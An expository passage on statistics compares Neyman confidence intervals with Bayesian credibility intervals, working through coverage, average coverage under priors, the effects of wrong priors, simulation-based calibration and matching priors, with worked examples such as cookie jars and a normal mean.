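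Neyman compared the statistician to a casino owner. Gamblers may bet on whatever they like, and in a suitably designed game the bank's chance of winning stays the same. The gambler's choice corresponds to the unknown θ, and a win for the bank corresponds to a correct interval. The owner can plan his business around that chance, but he cannot work out how the gamblers bet from where the ball stopped. Similarly, once the statistician has calculated the limits, he cannot use Neyman's probability theory to work out θ. Whether the stated level has any bearing on those particular limits is a separate question.

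### A valid procedure that ignores the data

The blog post *Universal confidence interval*, on John D. Cook's site, gives a 95% confidence procedure for any parameter. The procedure returns the whole real line with probability 0.95 and the empty set otherwise. For every θ, the result contains θ 95% of the time, so the procedure meets the definition. But it never uses the data, and neither result gives any information about θ.

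Neyman's ban on empty sets would exclude this procedure, but we could get around the ban by replacing the empty set with a single number drawn at random from a continuous distribution. That number equals θ with probability zero, so the coverage is still exactly 95% and the procedure is just as useless.

Coverage therefore can't be the only requirement. Neyman required an interval to contain the true value with the stated probability and any other value as rarely as possible. The table compares three 95% procedures for a normal mean. The first column gives a value's distance from the true θ in standard errors, and the others give the probability that each procedure's interval includes that value.

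| Distance from the true θ | x ± 1.96 | Everything below x + 1.645 | Whole line or empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 48% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| −1 | 83% | 99.6% | 95% |
| 0 (the true value) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| +1 | 83% | 74% | 95% |
| +2 | 48% | 36% | 95% |

The useless procedure includes every false value as often as the true one. The other two each have an advantage. The upper limit excludes values that are too high more often, but it almost never excludes values that are too low.

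Neyman called a procedure "shortest" if, whatever the true value is, it includes every false value at most as often as any other procedure with the same coverage. He proved that no shortest procedure exists for most of the sampling models used in practice, including the normal. The table shows why for the normal mean. Compared with the symmetric interval, the one-sided limit includes false values less often on one side of the truth and more often on the other. Neyman settled for considering only procedures that include the true value more often than any false one, which excludes the one-sided limit. Among these, he chose the one whose probability of including a value falls most steeply near the truth. For a normal mean, this is the familiar symmetric interval.

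A shortest 75% procedure exists for the random-number example. It gives the interval from the larger number to twice the larger number. If the two numbers are 0.1 and 1.9, that interval is 1.9 to 3.8. Another 75% procedure, which uses the average of the two numbers, gives 1.33 to 4. This interval includes values below 1.9, even though a range that ends below 1.9 could not have produced 1.9. The shortest procedure never includes impossible values, because its interval starts at the larger number.

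In 1977, Neyman repeated the comparison by computer, with ten numbers in each sample and a level of 90%. Both procedures covered the true value in about 90% of 100 simulated samples. On average, though, the interval built from the sample mean is about 0.66θ wide, compared with about 0.24θ for the one built from the largest number.

### What the guarantee rests on

The probabilities in step 1 come from the sampling model, so the guarantee holds only if the model is right. Neyman offered his three instructions to a statistician who is "certain" of the form of the model. In the laboratory example, if the standard deviation is really 15 instead of 10, the interval x ± 3.92 covers θ only 81% of the time. If the standard deviation is right but the instrument reads too high by one standard error, the coverage is 83%. A reader cannot detect either error from the reported interval.

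Thulin remarks that the binomial model is unusual because we can often be sure that it describes the data accurately. But even simple models can fail because of how people collect the data. Neyman describes Whitetop, a five-year American cloud-seeding experiment whose organisers said that they had properly randomized the days on which aircraft seeded the clouds. He and his colleagues found less rain on the seeded days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. They also found that some places 90 to 180 miles away had already had much less rain on those days in the hours before seeding began. Seeding could not have caused that, so they concluded that something had gone wrong with the randomization. Neyman wondered whether the crews had stayed on the ground when storms were forecast. Any probability calculated as if the days had been chosen at random was therefore unreliable.

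The user must also choose the procedure before seeing the data. Neyman credits this rule to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who applied it to the choice of a test. Suppose an analyst has two valid 95% procedures for a normal mean θ, one giving an upper limit of x + 1.645 standard errors and the other a lower limit of x − 1.645 standard errors. She reports the lower limit if x is positive and the upper limit if it is negative. If θ is zero, she is wrong whenever x is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero in either direction, which happens 10% of the time. Each limit has 95% coverage when used alone, but her combined procedure has only 90% coverage when θ is zero.

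Two statisticians may analyse the same data by different 95% procedures, with one reporting that θ is between 1 and 3 and the other that it is between 2 and 4. Neyman had seen people conclude that θ must then be between 2 and 3, and he knew of no theoretical basis for this. Each procedure can miss θ up to 5% of the time, and the overlap misses whenever either interval does, so its coverage could be as low as 90%. The two intervals might also not overlap at all, for example 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. Neyman advised users of the results to compare the long-run properties of the two procedures and make an informed choice between them.

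## What does a credibility interval guarantee?

A credibility interval limits the error rate over many uses only on average across parameter values, weighted by the prior. This guarantee is weaker than Neyman's, which limits the error rate at every parameter value and needs no prior.

### The averaging identity

Suppose we draw θ from the prior p(θ) and then x from the sampling model f(x|θ), and an analyst reports the set C(x). There are two ways to calculate the probability that C(x) contains θ.

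One way is to start from the parameter. For a given θ, the probability is cov(θ), and we average this over the prior. The other way is to start from the observation. The overall probability of x is m(x) = Σ p(θ) f(x|θ), with the sum over all θ. Once x has occurred, the probability that the set contains θ is its credibility, and we average this over the possible observations. Both calculations give the same probability, so

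Σ p(θ) cov(θ) = Σ m(x) cred(x),

with the left sum over θ and the right sum over x.

Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives p(θ) f(x|θ) = m(x) p(θ|x) for every pair of θ and x. Summing each side over all pairs with θ in C(x) gives the two sides of the identity. This is why the cookie-jar averages came to 78.75% both down the columns and along the rows. When θ is continuous, integrals replace the sums. Harris and Breheny (2025) prove that version in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, with the main condition that the sampling model is correct.

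If the credibility is exactly 95% for every observation, the right-hand side is 95% of the total probability of all observations, which is 1, so the average coverage is exactly 95%. If the credibility is at least 95% for every observation, the average coverage is at least 95%.

The gardener's seeds show the second case. With the merchant's records as the prior (10%, 30% and 60%), these are the 80% highest-posterior sets:

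| Sprouts | Overall probability | Set | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | {0.2, 0.5} | 98.4% |
| 1 | 13.1% | {0.2, 0.5} | 88.3% |
| 2 | 22.0% | {0.5, 0.8} | 93.0% |
| 3 | 32.3% | {0.5, 0.8} | 99.2% |
| 4 | 26.5% | {0.8} | 92.9% |

The average credibility, weighted by the second column, is 94.7%. The coverage is 81.9% for packets with a rate of 0.2, 93.8% for 0.5 and 97.3% for 0.8, and their average, weighted by the prior, is also 94.7%. Both averages are well above 80% because adding a whole packet type to a set raises the set's credibility by a large amount.

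Average coverage under the prior puts only a loose lower limit on the coverage for each value of θ. If the average coverage is 1−α, the total probability of error is α. One value θ contributes p(θ) × (1 − cov(θ)) to that total, which can't exceed α, so cov(θ) is at least 1 − α/p(θ). At the 95% level, coverage must be at least 90% for a value with a prior probability of 50%, and at least 50% for a value with a prior probability of 10%. For a value with a prior probability of 5% or less, the limit is zero or negative, so coverage could be zero. Jar B had a prior probability of 25% and the child's sister worked at the 70% level, so her average coverage didn't prevent her coverage for B from falling to 20%, or even to zero. When θ has a continuous prior, each value has probability zero, so average coverage sets no minimum for the coverage at any single value.

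The identity also needs a proper prior. The last step of the proof in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* requires the prior probabilities to add up to one. For a flat prior on an unlimited range, the same paper defines average coverage as the limit of the average coverage under a flat prior from zero to some maximum, as that maximum grows without bound. This doesn't work for every improper prior. When particle physicists count events from a signal of unknown rate s and a known background, a prior proportional to 1/s puts the entire posterior at s = 0, whatever the count. The upper limit for s is then always zero, so its coverage is zero for every positive rate.

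### A normal mean with a normal prior

Suppose a laboratory measures θ once and gets x, which has a normal distribution around θ with a standard deviation of 1. The prior for θ is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The measurement and the prior are equally precise, so the posterior is centred halfway between x and 0, at x/2. Its variance is 1/2, which makes its standard deviation 0.707. Since 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386, the 95% credibility interval is

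x/2 ± 1.386.

To find the coverage, fix θ. The interval contains θ when x/2 is within 1.386 of it, or equivalently when x is between 2θ − 2.772 and 2θ + 2.772. Subtracting θ leaves the measurement error x − θ, which has to be between θ − 2.772 and θ + 2.772. The error has a standard normal distribution, whose cumulative probability we write as Φ, so

cov(θ) = Φ(2.772 + θ) − Φ(θ − 2.772).

| True θ | Coverage of x/2 ± 1.386 | Coverage of x ± 1.96 |
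|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 95% |

The coverage falls because the prior pulls every interval towards zero. If θ is 3 and the measurement is also exactly 3, the interval is 1.5 ± 1.386, or 0.11 to 2.89, which excludes 3. The interval includes 3 only if the measurement is at least 3.23. When θ is near zero, the pull raises the coverage because it moves the interval towards θ.

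We can confirm that the average is 95% by dividing the prior into bands and finding the average coverage within each one.

| Distance of θ from 0 | Share of the prior | Average coverage in the band | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 68.3% | 98.6% | 67.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% | 91.0% | 24.7% |
| 2 to 3 | 4.3% | 67.2% | 2.9% |
| More than 3 | 0.3% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 95.0% |

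Coverage is above 95% for values of θ within about 1.13 of zero, which have 74% of the prior probability, and below 95% for values farther from zero. Harris and Breheny plot the same model at the 80% level and find the same pattern, with coverage above 80% where the prior density is high and below 80% where it is low.

The credibility interval is 29% narrower than the usual confidence interval, with a width of 2.77 instead of 3.92. An analyst using the confidence interval would need twice as many measurements to get the same width. The credibility interval has low coverage at large values of θ, but such values are rare if the prior is right.

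### What a wrong prior does

Suppose the analyst still uses the prior with standard deviation 1, but the true parameters come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Her interval is centred at x/2, and θ − x/2 is half the difference between θ and the measurement error. It has variance (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118. Her interval extends only 1.386/1.118 = 1.24 standard deviations in each direction, so its average coverage is 78.5%.

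The same calculation for other standard deviations gives the following results.

| Standard deviation of the true parameters | Average coverage of her "95%" intervals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% |
| 1 (as she assumed) | 95.0% |
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 61.9% |
| 5 | 41.3% |

A prior centred in the wrong place also lowers average coverage. If the true parameters have the standard deviation she assumed but a mean of 2 instead of 0, her average coverage is 70.7%. In each of these cases, she calculates a credibility of exactly 95% after every observation, because the calculation uses her own prior.

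Assuming too large a standard deviation for the prior does much less harm than assuming too small a one. Suppose an analyst assumes a standard deviation of 2 when the true one is 1. Her interval is then 0.8x ± 1.753, and its average coverage is 96.6%. Its width is 3.51, compared with 2.77 under the correct prior. An analyst who is unsure how widely the parameters vary therefore has a reason to choose the wider prior, since the mistake widens her interval somewhat but reduces average coverage little or not at all.

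Harris and Breheny used simulations to test a more complicated case, the lasso, a regression method that shrinks estimated coefficients towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. Its shrinkage is equivalent to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. They built 80% intervals from this prior for about 100 coefficients at a time, and varied the pattern of the true coefficients. With 100 observations, the average coverage was 79.6% when the pattern matched the prior, 68.8% when most of the true coefficients were far from zero, at the two ends of a range, and 91.0% when all but ten were exactly zero.

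Increasing the data to 1,000 observations raised the low figure to 79.9%, because the data then outweighed the prior. The case with only ten non-zero coefficients stayed at about 90%.

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) addresses the same kind of mismatch. Because analysts rarely know the distribution that produced their parameters, the paper recommends adjusting posterior intervals until they are confidence intervals, whose average coverage is at least the stated level under any such distribution. It leaves open how often popular priors lead to serious undercoverage in practice.

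### Two readings of the prior

All these calculations treat θ as if it came from a distribution, but people mean different things by this.

Sometimes there is a real population of parameters, like the merchant's stock of seed packets. A laboratory that measures thousands of similar quantities over the years has one too, even if nobody has recorded it. Average coverage is then a frequency, the share of the laboratory's intervals that contain their true values, and the laboratory could check it if those values later became known. The prior can also be wrong, in the sense that it doesn't match the population.

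Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, argue that frequentists should care about average coverage too. Like Neyman, they consider a series of different problems, so the success rate people experience is the average of the coverage over the parameter values in those problems. This average depends on which values occur unless the coverage is the same for every value.

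Bayarri and Berger give the example of a 95% interval for a proportion based on 50 trials. Its coverage jumps up and down as θ changes, with a minimum of 88.4% at θ = 0.049 and θ = 0.951, so by the textbook definition it is only an 88.4% confidence procedure. Bayarri and Berger instead average the coverage over a small neighbourhood of each θ, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the result is always close to 95%. They argue that a "practical frequentist" should be quite pleased with this interval, because θ is unlikely to be 0.049 in every one of a series of real problems. This argument is convincing when the coverage is low only in narrow ranges of θ, as it is here. It does not work in the normal example, where the coverage is low for every θ beyond 2 and averaging over a neighbourhood would not hide that.

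They hold Bayesians to a matching standard, writing that "something would be seriously wrong" if someone's 90% credibility intervals contained the unknown quantity only about 70% of the time over a career.

If the prior is instead a state of belief about a single fixed number, as Jeffreys thought, average coverage is the probability the analyst assigns, before she sees the data, to her interval containing θ. If she could repeat the experiment many times with the same θ, the fraction of her intervals containing θ would approach cov(θ), which in the normal example is 99.4% if θ is 0 and 41.0% if θ is 3. She doesn't know the true coverage, and 95% is her expectation of it. She thinks there is a 74% probability that it is above 95%, and about a 5% probability that it is below 78%.

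On this reading, we can't check the prior against a population, so it is harder to say what would make a prior wrong. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Donald Rubin (1984) argued that an applied Bayesian needs frequency calculations as well as Bayes' rule. He wanted statisticians to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice", because comparing stated probabilities with the frequencies of real events can show that the probabilities are wrong. *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011) describes this approach, now known as calibrated Bayes, as using frequentist methods to develop and check a model and Bayesian methods for inference once the model is in place.

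Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, calls it "essentially impossible in practice" for Bayesians to have good coverage whatever the true parameter value is. He proposes a more modest aim, which is coverage close to 95% for the parameter values that could plausibly have produced the observed data. Neyman looks instead at the lowest coverage over all possible parameter values, and a strict Bayesian looks at an average weighted by a prior that may be unreliable.

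In the normal example, after a measurement of 0, the parameter values that fit the data best are near 0, where the coverage is 99%, so the interval is if anything too cautious. After a measurement of 4, they are near 4, where the coverage is 11%, so by Rubin's standard the analyst shouldn't trust the credibility interval, which runs from 0.61 to 3.39. The measurement of 4 is also a reason to doubt the prior, because if the prior were right, a measurement at least that far from zero would occur in only about one experiment in 200.

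### Simulation-based calibration

For most realistic models, nobody can write down the posterior. Analysts rely on software that approximates it, and the software can contain mistakes. The averaging identity provides a test, because correct 95% credibility intervals must cover 95% of the time when the parameters really do come from the prior. On a computer, we can make sure that they do:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior.
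2. Simulate data from the sampling model with that θ.
3. Give the data to the software and obtain its 95% interval.
4. Record whether the interval contains the θ drawn in step 1, and repeat many times.

In 1,000 rounds, correct software should succeed about 950 times, give or take 14.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fuller version that tests every level at once. In each round, the software draws a sample from its posterior, for example 99 values, and we count how many are below the true θ. Once the data are fixed, the true θ and correct posterior draws have the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely and a histogram of the counts should be flat. If it is U-shaped, the true value is too often at the extremes because the posteriors are too narrow. If it has a hump in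 the middle, they are too wide, and if it slopes, they are off to one side.

Each round of the test needs a new draw of θ. If a programmer ran every round at θ = 3 in the normal example, the intervals would miss 59% of the time, and the programmer might look for a bug in correct code. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and checking models, gives this reason for preferring simulation-based calibration to a test at a single known parameter value.

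The method can't detect a wrong prior, because it draws the parameters from that prior. For the analyst whose true parameters had a standard deviation of 2, the intervals would contain the true parameter 95% of the time in simulation but 78.5% of the time in use. Talts and colleagues state that the method checks only the computation, and Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, add that it can't reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the real data.

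Even within the simulation, an average can hide errors. Suppose faulty software ignores the data and always returns the prior. In the normal example, it would report −1.96 to 1.96 after every measurement. This interval covers 95% of the θ values drawn from the prior, so the software passes the coverage check, although coverage is 100% for values inside the interval and zero for values outside it. The histogram of counts is also flat. Modrák and colleagues show that we can catch this fault by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as θ, such as the probability of the data under each value of θ.

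Errors in different parts of the parameter space can also cancel each other out. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, give this as a reason to run the check around the analyst's actual data. They use the posterior from the real data as the new prior, draw θ from it, simulate further data, fit the model to the real and simulated data together, and look at the ranks as before. In one of their tests, on a model with 50 groups of five observations each, the software failed only in a small region, so the usual check missed the problem even with many repetitions. The new check found it. The new check still gives an average, but only over the parameter values that remain plausible given the real data.

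In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) test posteriors at one fixed parameter value. Their parameter measures how far the density variations of the early Universe departed from a normal distribution. Cosmologists have one Universe with one value of this parameter, so average coverage over many values does not describe their situation. The researchers trained a neural network to approximate the posterior, using 1,000 simulated universes with values from −300 to 300. The network passed the standard coverage checks. They then compared its posteriors with those from a conventional calculation in 1,000 simulations with the parameter fixed at zero.

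The two methods agreed well on the centre of the posterior, but less well on its width and tails. The clearest problem was that when the network received two summaries of the data together, its posteriors were often too wide. They could be wider than those from either summary alone, although extra data should on average make a correct posterior narrower. Disagreement at a fixed value is weaker evidence of an error on its own, because the conventional calculation is an approximation. Low coverage at a fixed value isn't proof of an error either, because the exact intervals in the normal example cover θ = 3 only 41% of the time.

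## Why can no prior make the two the same in general?

In the normal example, the analyst's 95% credibility intervals covered θ = 3 only 41% of the time. A better prior can sometimes prevent such a shortfall, and for the cookie jars there is a prior whose credibility sets meet the coverage guarantee. But some confidence procedures do not correspond to any prior. Also, if the credibility is exactly 95% after every observation, the coverage can't be above 95% for every parameter value, so if it varies, it must be below 95% for some values.

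### Confidence sets that no prior reproduces

The brother reported the empty set for a chipless cookie. Every type of jar contains at least one chipless cookie, so Bayes' rule gives a posterior for this observation under any prior. The empty set contains no jars, so its posterior probability is always zero, and no prior can give it a credibility of 70%.

The empty set makes this problem easy to see, but removing it does not solve the problem. If the brother had chosen zero to three chips for jar B, the alternative that Winstein mentions, his sets would be {B} after zero chips, {B, C, D} after one, {A, B} after two, {B} after three and {C} after four. None of these sets is empty, and their coverage would be 70% for A, 75% for B, 87% for C and 70% for D.

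There is still no prior that gives all five sets 70% credibility. Here b and c are the prior probabilities of jars B and C.

- After four chips, {C} needs 67c to be at least 70% of the row's total, which is at least 25b + 67c. This requires c ≥ 0.87b.
- After zero chips, {B} needs 12b to be at least 70% of the row's total, which is at least 12b + 13c. This requires c ≤ 0.40b.

The two conditions contradict each other, since {B} can't have any credibility unless b is above zero. To believe the four-chip report, a person would have to think C jars are almost as common as B jars, but to believe the chipless report, they would have to think C jars are less than half as common.

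Confidence and credibility can differ even when the confidence procedure is optimal. *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems* (Müller and Norets, 2016) gives an example with two parameter values and three possible observations. Observation 1 has probability 95% under θ₁ and 2.5% under θ₂, observation 2 has these probabilities reversed, and observation 3 has probability 2.5% under both. The 95% confidence procedure with the smallest average size, which also comes from the most powerful tests, reports {θ₁} after observation 1, {θ₂} after observation 2 and the empty set after observation 3. Observation 3 is equally probable under both values, so it should not change our opinion, and the natural report would be both values. But the first two observations already give the procedure 95% coverage, so reporting any value after the third would increase its average size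 unnecessarily.

Empty confidence sets can also occur in applied work. Economists use instrumental variables to estimate the effect of one quantity on another when they can't run an experiment, but the method works badly when those variables are only weakly related to the supposed cause. For one such setting, with three weak variables and a large sample, Müller and Norets calculate that a standard 95% interval is empty about 1.2% of the time. An economist will notice an empty interval, but in some other samples the same procedure gives a very short but nonempty interval, and a reader would probably conclude that the data were highly informative.

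### Why exact credibility forces a shortfall

The other obstacle concerns credibility sets, and it follows from the averaging identity in the previous section:

Σ p(θ) cov(θ) = Σ m(x) cred(x).

Suppose the prior is proper and the credibility is exactly 1−α after every observation. The right-hand side is then 1−α. The prior weights add up to one, so we can subtract 1−α inside the sum on the left and get

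Σ p(θ) [cov(θ) − (1−α)] = 0.

Now suppose the coverage is at least 1−α for every θ. Then no term in the sum is negative, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. The coverage must therefore be exactly 1−α at every θ with positive prior probability.

So if the coverage is above 1−α at one value with positive prior probability, it must be below 1−α at another. The analyst's intervals covered θ = 0 in 99.4% of samples, so they must have covered some other values less than 95% of the time. For a continuous θ, an integral replaces the sum, and coverage that is never below 1−α must be exactly 1−α except possibly on a set of values with zero prior probability.

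The result does not restrict coverage at values the prior excludes. *Existence of matching priors on compact spaces* (Duanmu, Roy and Smith, 2020) gives an example with a single trial that succeeds with unknown probability θ. At the 95% level, the procedure reports every θ below 0.95 after a failure and every θ above 0.05 after a success. The prior puts half its weight on θ = 0.05 and half on θ = 0.95. After a failure, the posterior probability of θ = 0.05 is 95%, so the reported set has exactly 95% credibility. By symmetry, the same holds after a success.

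The coverage is 100% for every θ strictly between 0.05 and 0.95, because the procedure includes these values after either outcome. When θ is 0.05, the procedure includes it only after a failure, which has probability 95%. When θ is 0.95, the procedure includes it only after a success, which also has probability 95%. So this procedure is both a confidence procedure and a credibility procedure, and its coverage is exactly 95% at the only two values with prior weight, as the proof requires.

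Nobody would choose this prior for any other reason. Someone who held it would be certain that the trial succeeds either 5% or 95% of the time. The prior also changes with the level of the interval. For a 90% interval, the same construction puts the weight on 10% and 90%, so a person who wanted both a 90% and a 95% interval would need two incompatible opinions about the same trial.

Bahamyirou and Marchand, in *On the discrepancy between Bayes credibility and frequentist probability of coverage*, examine a case where the shortfall in coverage is large for a whole class of priors. A quantity θ is known to lie between −1 and 1, and it is measured once with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 1. With a uniform prior and 95% highest-posterior-density intervals, the coverage is at least 95% when θ is within about 0.69 of zero. It falls sharply nearer the ends, to about 82% at −1 and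 1.

Marchand's group tried to raise the minimum by changing the prior and by choosing the credibility intervals differently. Bahamyirou and Marchand then proved that this could not work for any prior with a continuous density symmetric about zero, as long as the end points of the interval move up as x does, or stay put, and swap with a change of sign when x changes sign. The argument is short:

1. A 95% credibility interval can't be the whole range from −1 to 1, because that would have a credibility of 100%.
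2. Suppose the interval for some positive x reached down to −1. By symmetry, the interval for −x would reach up to 1. Because −x is less than x, the interval for −x would also reach down to −1, so it would be the whole range, which step 1 rules out.
3. So the interval leaves out −1 whenever x is positive. If θ is −1, a positive x has a probability of 16%, and the coverage at −1 is at most 84%.

If θ is known to within half a standard deviation of the error, the same argument gives a ceiling of 69%. Increasing the credibility to 99% does not raise these ceilings, since step 1 applies to any level below 100%. It does reduce how much prior weight the poorly covered values can have. With exact 99% credibility, the average probability of a miss is 1%, so values that the interval misses at least 16% of the time can have at most about 6% of the prior weight.

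A confidence procedure avoids this ceiling by sometimes reporting the whole range. If we cut off the parts of the usual interval x ± 1.96 that fall outside −1 to 1, its coverage is still exactly 95%. The cut interval is the whole range when x is within 0.96 of zero, which happens 66% of the time if θ is 0, and it is empty when x is more than 2.96 from zero. Under every prior on this range, its credibility is 100% when it is the whole range and zero when it is empty. Bahamyirou and Marchand show that every 95% confidence interval with the same symmetry must sometimes be the whole range in this problem. They call this an unattractive feature and suspect that few users know about it.

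The proof from the identity does not cover improper priors. With a flat prior for an unbounded normal mean, 95% credibility intervals have exactly 95% coverage at every value of the mean. Bondar (1977), in *A Conditional Confidence Principle*, proved a similar limit for many models with a symmetry, without needing a proper prior. If a credibility set comes from the prior that fits the symmetry, its lowest coverage can't be higher than its credibility.

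### A prior that works for the jars

The proof assumes that the credibility is exactly the stated level. By definition, a credibility set only needs credibility of at least that level, and with four jars the sets usually exceed it, so they may also meet the coverage guarantee.

Suppose Bayesia's prior probabilities are 25% for jar A, 35% for B, 28% for C and 12% for D. As before, she adds jars in order of posterior probability until their total reaches 70%.

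| Chips | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D | Set | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 32.1% | 28.6% | {B, C, D} | 97.8% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 31.8% | 26.8% | 40.2% | {B, D} | 72.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 32.3% | 0% | 0.5% | {A, B} | 99.5% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0% | 0.8% | {A, B} | 99.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 31.7% | 67.9% | 0.4% | {B, C} | 99.6% |

We calculate the coverage from the original percentages of cookies in each jar. Jar A is in the sets for two and three chips, so its coverage is 70 + 28 = 98%. Jar B is in every set, so its coverage is 100%. Coverage is 13 + 67 = 80% for jar C and 27 + 70 = 97% for jar D. All four are above 70%, so these sets satisfy both definitions. They also resolve her brother's complaint about type-B days, and she never reports an empty set.

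This works because three of the five sets fall just short of 70% until she adds one more jar, which takes them almost 30 points over. That excess supplies the extra coverage. After two chips, jar A has a posterior probability of 67.3%, so she has to add B. After four chips, C has 67.9%, so she has to add another jar. After no chips, B and C together have 69.2%, so she has to add D.

The price is that this prior came from a search of the table. It does not reflect any belief about what the delivery company sends. Its average coverage is

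0.25 × 98 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.28 × 80 + 0.12 × 97 = 93.5%,

although she asked for only 70%. If the four types are in fact equally common, her sets contain 2.13 jars on average, compared with 1.53 for her original credibility sets and 1.89 for her brother's confidence sets. She now has a credibility procedure with good coverage, but it is less precise than the confidence procedure she criticized.

The result is also fragile. If she moves five percentage points of prior probability from B to A, the posterior probability of jar A reaches 74.2% after two chips, and that of jar C reaches 71.1% after four. Each jar then forms a set by itself, and the coverage of jar B falls from 100% to 51%. The same can happen at a lower credibility level. If she keeps the prior she found by searching but wants 65% sets, A and C again form sets by themselves, and the coverage of B is again 51%. Like the prior for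 the single trial, this one suits a particular level.

*A mathematical characterization of confidence as valid belief* (2017) makes a general version of this complaint, arguing that having to pick a particular prior to get valid coverage "strips away almost all that is genuinely Bayesian" from the method. This seems right if the prior is supposed to be Bayesia's opinion about the jars, because her opinion should not change when she switches from 70% sets to 65% sets. The objection is less damaging if she uses the prior only to generate sets and does not mind that the credibilities don't represent anyone's beliefs.

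### Weighting columns does not fix them

In the cookie-jar tables, the credibility requirement is that the cells a method selects make up at least 70% of every row after weighting. The coverage requirement is that they make up at least 70% of every column.

A prior multiplies every cell in a column by the same number. It therefore changes the shares within a row, whose cells belong to different columns, but not the shares within a column. For example, if we raise the prior probability of jar B from 25% to 35%, 25 of its 100 cookies still have four chips.

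The prior can therefore affect coverage only indirectly, by changing which jars Bayesia selects in each row. She selects them by applying Bayes' rule to that row alone, without using the column totals. Jar B needs to be in at least four of the five sets, but under equal priors she had reason to include it in only one. For every row to include B, the prior found by the search has to make B the most common jar and keep A and C just below 70%.

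### Do such priors exist?

In 2009 Cyan, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether calibration and rational decisions are mutually exclusive. Calibration here means that intervals stated with 95% probability contain the truth 95% of the time. Cyan considered choosing a prior for someone who knows very little about a quantity by requiring its posterior intervals to have valid confidence coverage. The post's summary says that no prior can guarantee this, but the longer text makes a weaker claim. There Cyan writes that the programme "does not succeed in full generality", allows for a few special kinds of data where it does, and expects coverage elsewhere to be at best approximately right with large amounts of data.

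A reply in the comments uses the physicist Jean Perrin's measurement of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, as an example. Suppose a billion scientists repeat his experiment and each calculates a posterior interval. According to the reply, the right proportion of these intervals is guaranteed to be correct if the scientists' priors are calibrated as a group, or if everyone uses a matching prior, where one exists. Average coverage over a prior does not help these scientists, because Avogadro's number has only one value and they need good coverage at that value.

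Cyan's post reports results from the statistical literature without proving them. It supports the claim about shortfalls for most models, where the coverage of exact credibility intervals varies with the parameter and so must be too low somewhere. It doesn't establish that no prior ever gives credibility sets with guaranteed coverage, and the prior found for the jars is a counterexample. Cyan could reply that calibration means coverage equal to the stated level, so coverage of 98% or 100% doesn't qualify when the stated level is 70%. The post considers only the coverage of posterior intervals, so it has no bearing on whether a confidence procedure corresponds to some prior.

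Even with that stricter meaning, such priors can exist when the parameter has finitely many values. Müller and Norets (2016) prove in *Coverage Inducing Priors in Nonstandard Inference Problems* that, under a continuity condition, there is then a prior for which a 1−α credibility set is also a 1−α confidence set. They allow the sets to be random so that the credibility can be exactly 1−α. For example, under equal priors, Bayesia's set {A} after two chips has a credibility of 73.7%, which she could lower to 70% by including A only 95% of the time.

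Counting makes the result less surprising. There is one coverage requirement for each of the four jars, but the averaging identity links them, so only three are independent, and a prior over four jars has three numbers to adjust. This count is not a proof, and matching can fail in other cases. Müller and Norets cite 1974 work by Joshi which implies that, when the parameter is unbounded, no proper prior gives one-sided intervals with the stated coverage.

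Duanmu and colleagues describe the usual view among statisticians as close to Cyan's, that matching priors are rare and occur mostly in very symmetric problems. They quote a 2011 paper in which Donald Fraser asserted, without argument, that Bayesian and confidence results differ unless the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data. They conclude that whether a matching prior exists depends on the kind of credibility set as well as on the model. The extreme case is a useless procedure that ignores the data and randomly reports either every parameter value, with probability 95%, or none. Before the random draw, its credibility is 95% under every prior, the same as its coverage. Anyone claiming that no prior works therefore has to specify which sets they mean.

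In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin remarks that calibration whatever the truth is "essentially impossible in practice". He says he learned this from fairly trivial examples. One arose in the early 1980s, when he was trying to demonstrate the superiority of Bayesian methods for surveys. In another, he and Paul Rosenbaum found that rules for when to stop collecting data affect the validity of Bayesian inferences unless the model and the prior are both correct. His remark is therefore a lesson from practice, where an analyst rarely has a correct model, and does not show that matching priors are mathematically impossible. A matching prior would not remove the difficulty, because its coverage is guaranteed only if the sampling model used to find it is right.

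## When do the two coincide, exactly or nearly?

If credibility is exactly 95% after every observation, coverage must either be exactly 95% at every parameter value with prior weight or fall below 95% at some of them. It is exactly 95% at all of them when the parameter values are interchangeable, and nearly so in many problems with plenty of data.

### Symmetric jars

Suppose there are four types of jar and four kinds of cookie. Each type of jar contains the four kinds in the percentages 70, 20, 8 and 2, but in the table each jar's column starts one row lower than the column before it, and entries that run off the bottom return to the top.

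| Cookie | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 70 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Kind 2 | 20 | 70 | 2 | 8 |
| Kind 3 | 8 | 20 | 70 | 2 |
| Kind 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 70 |

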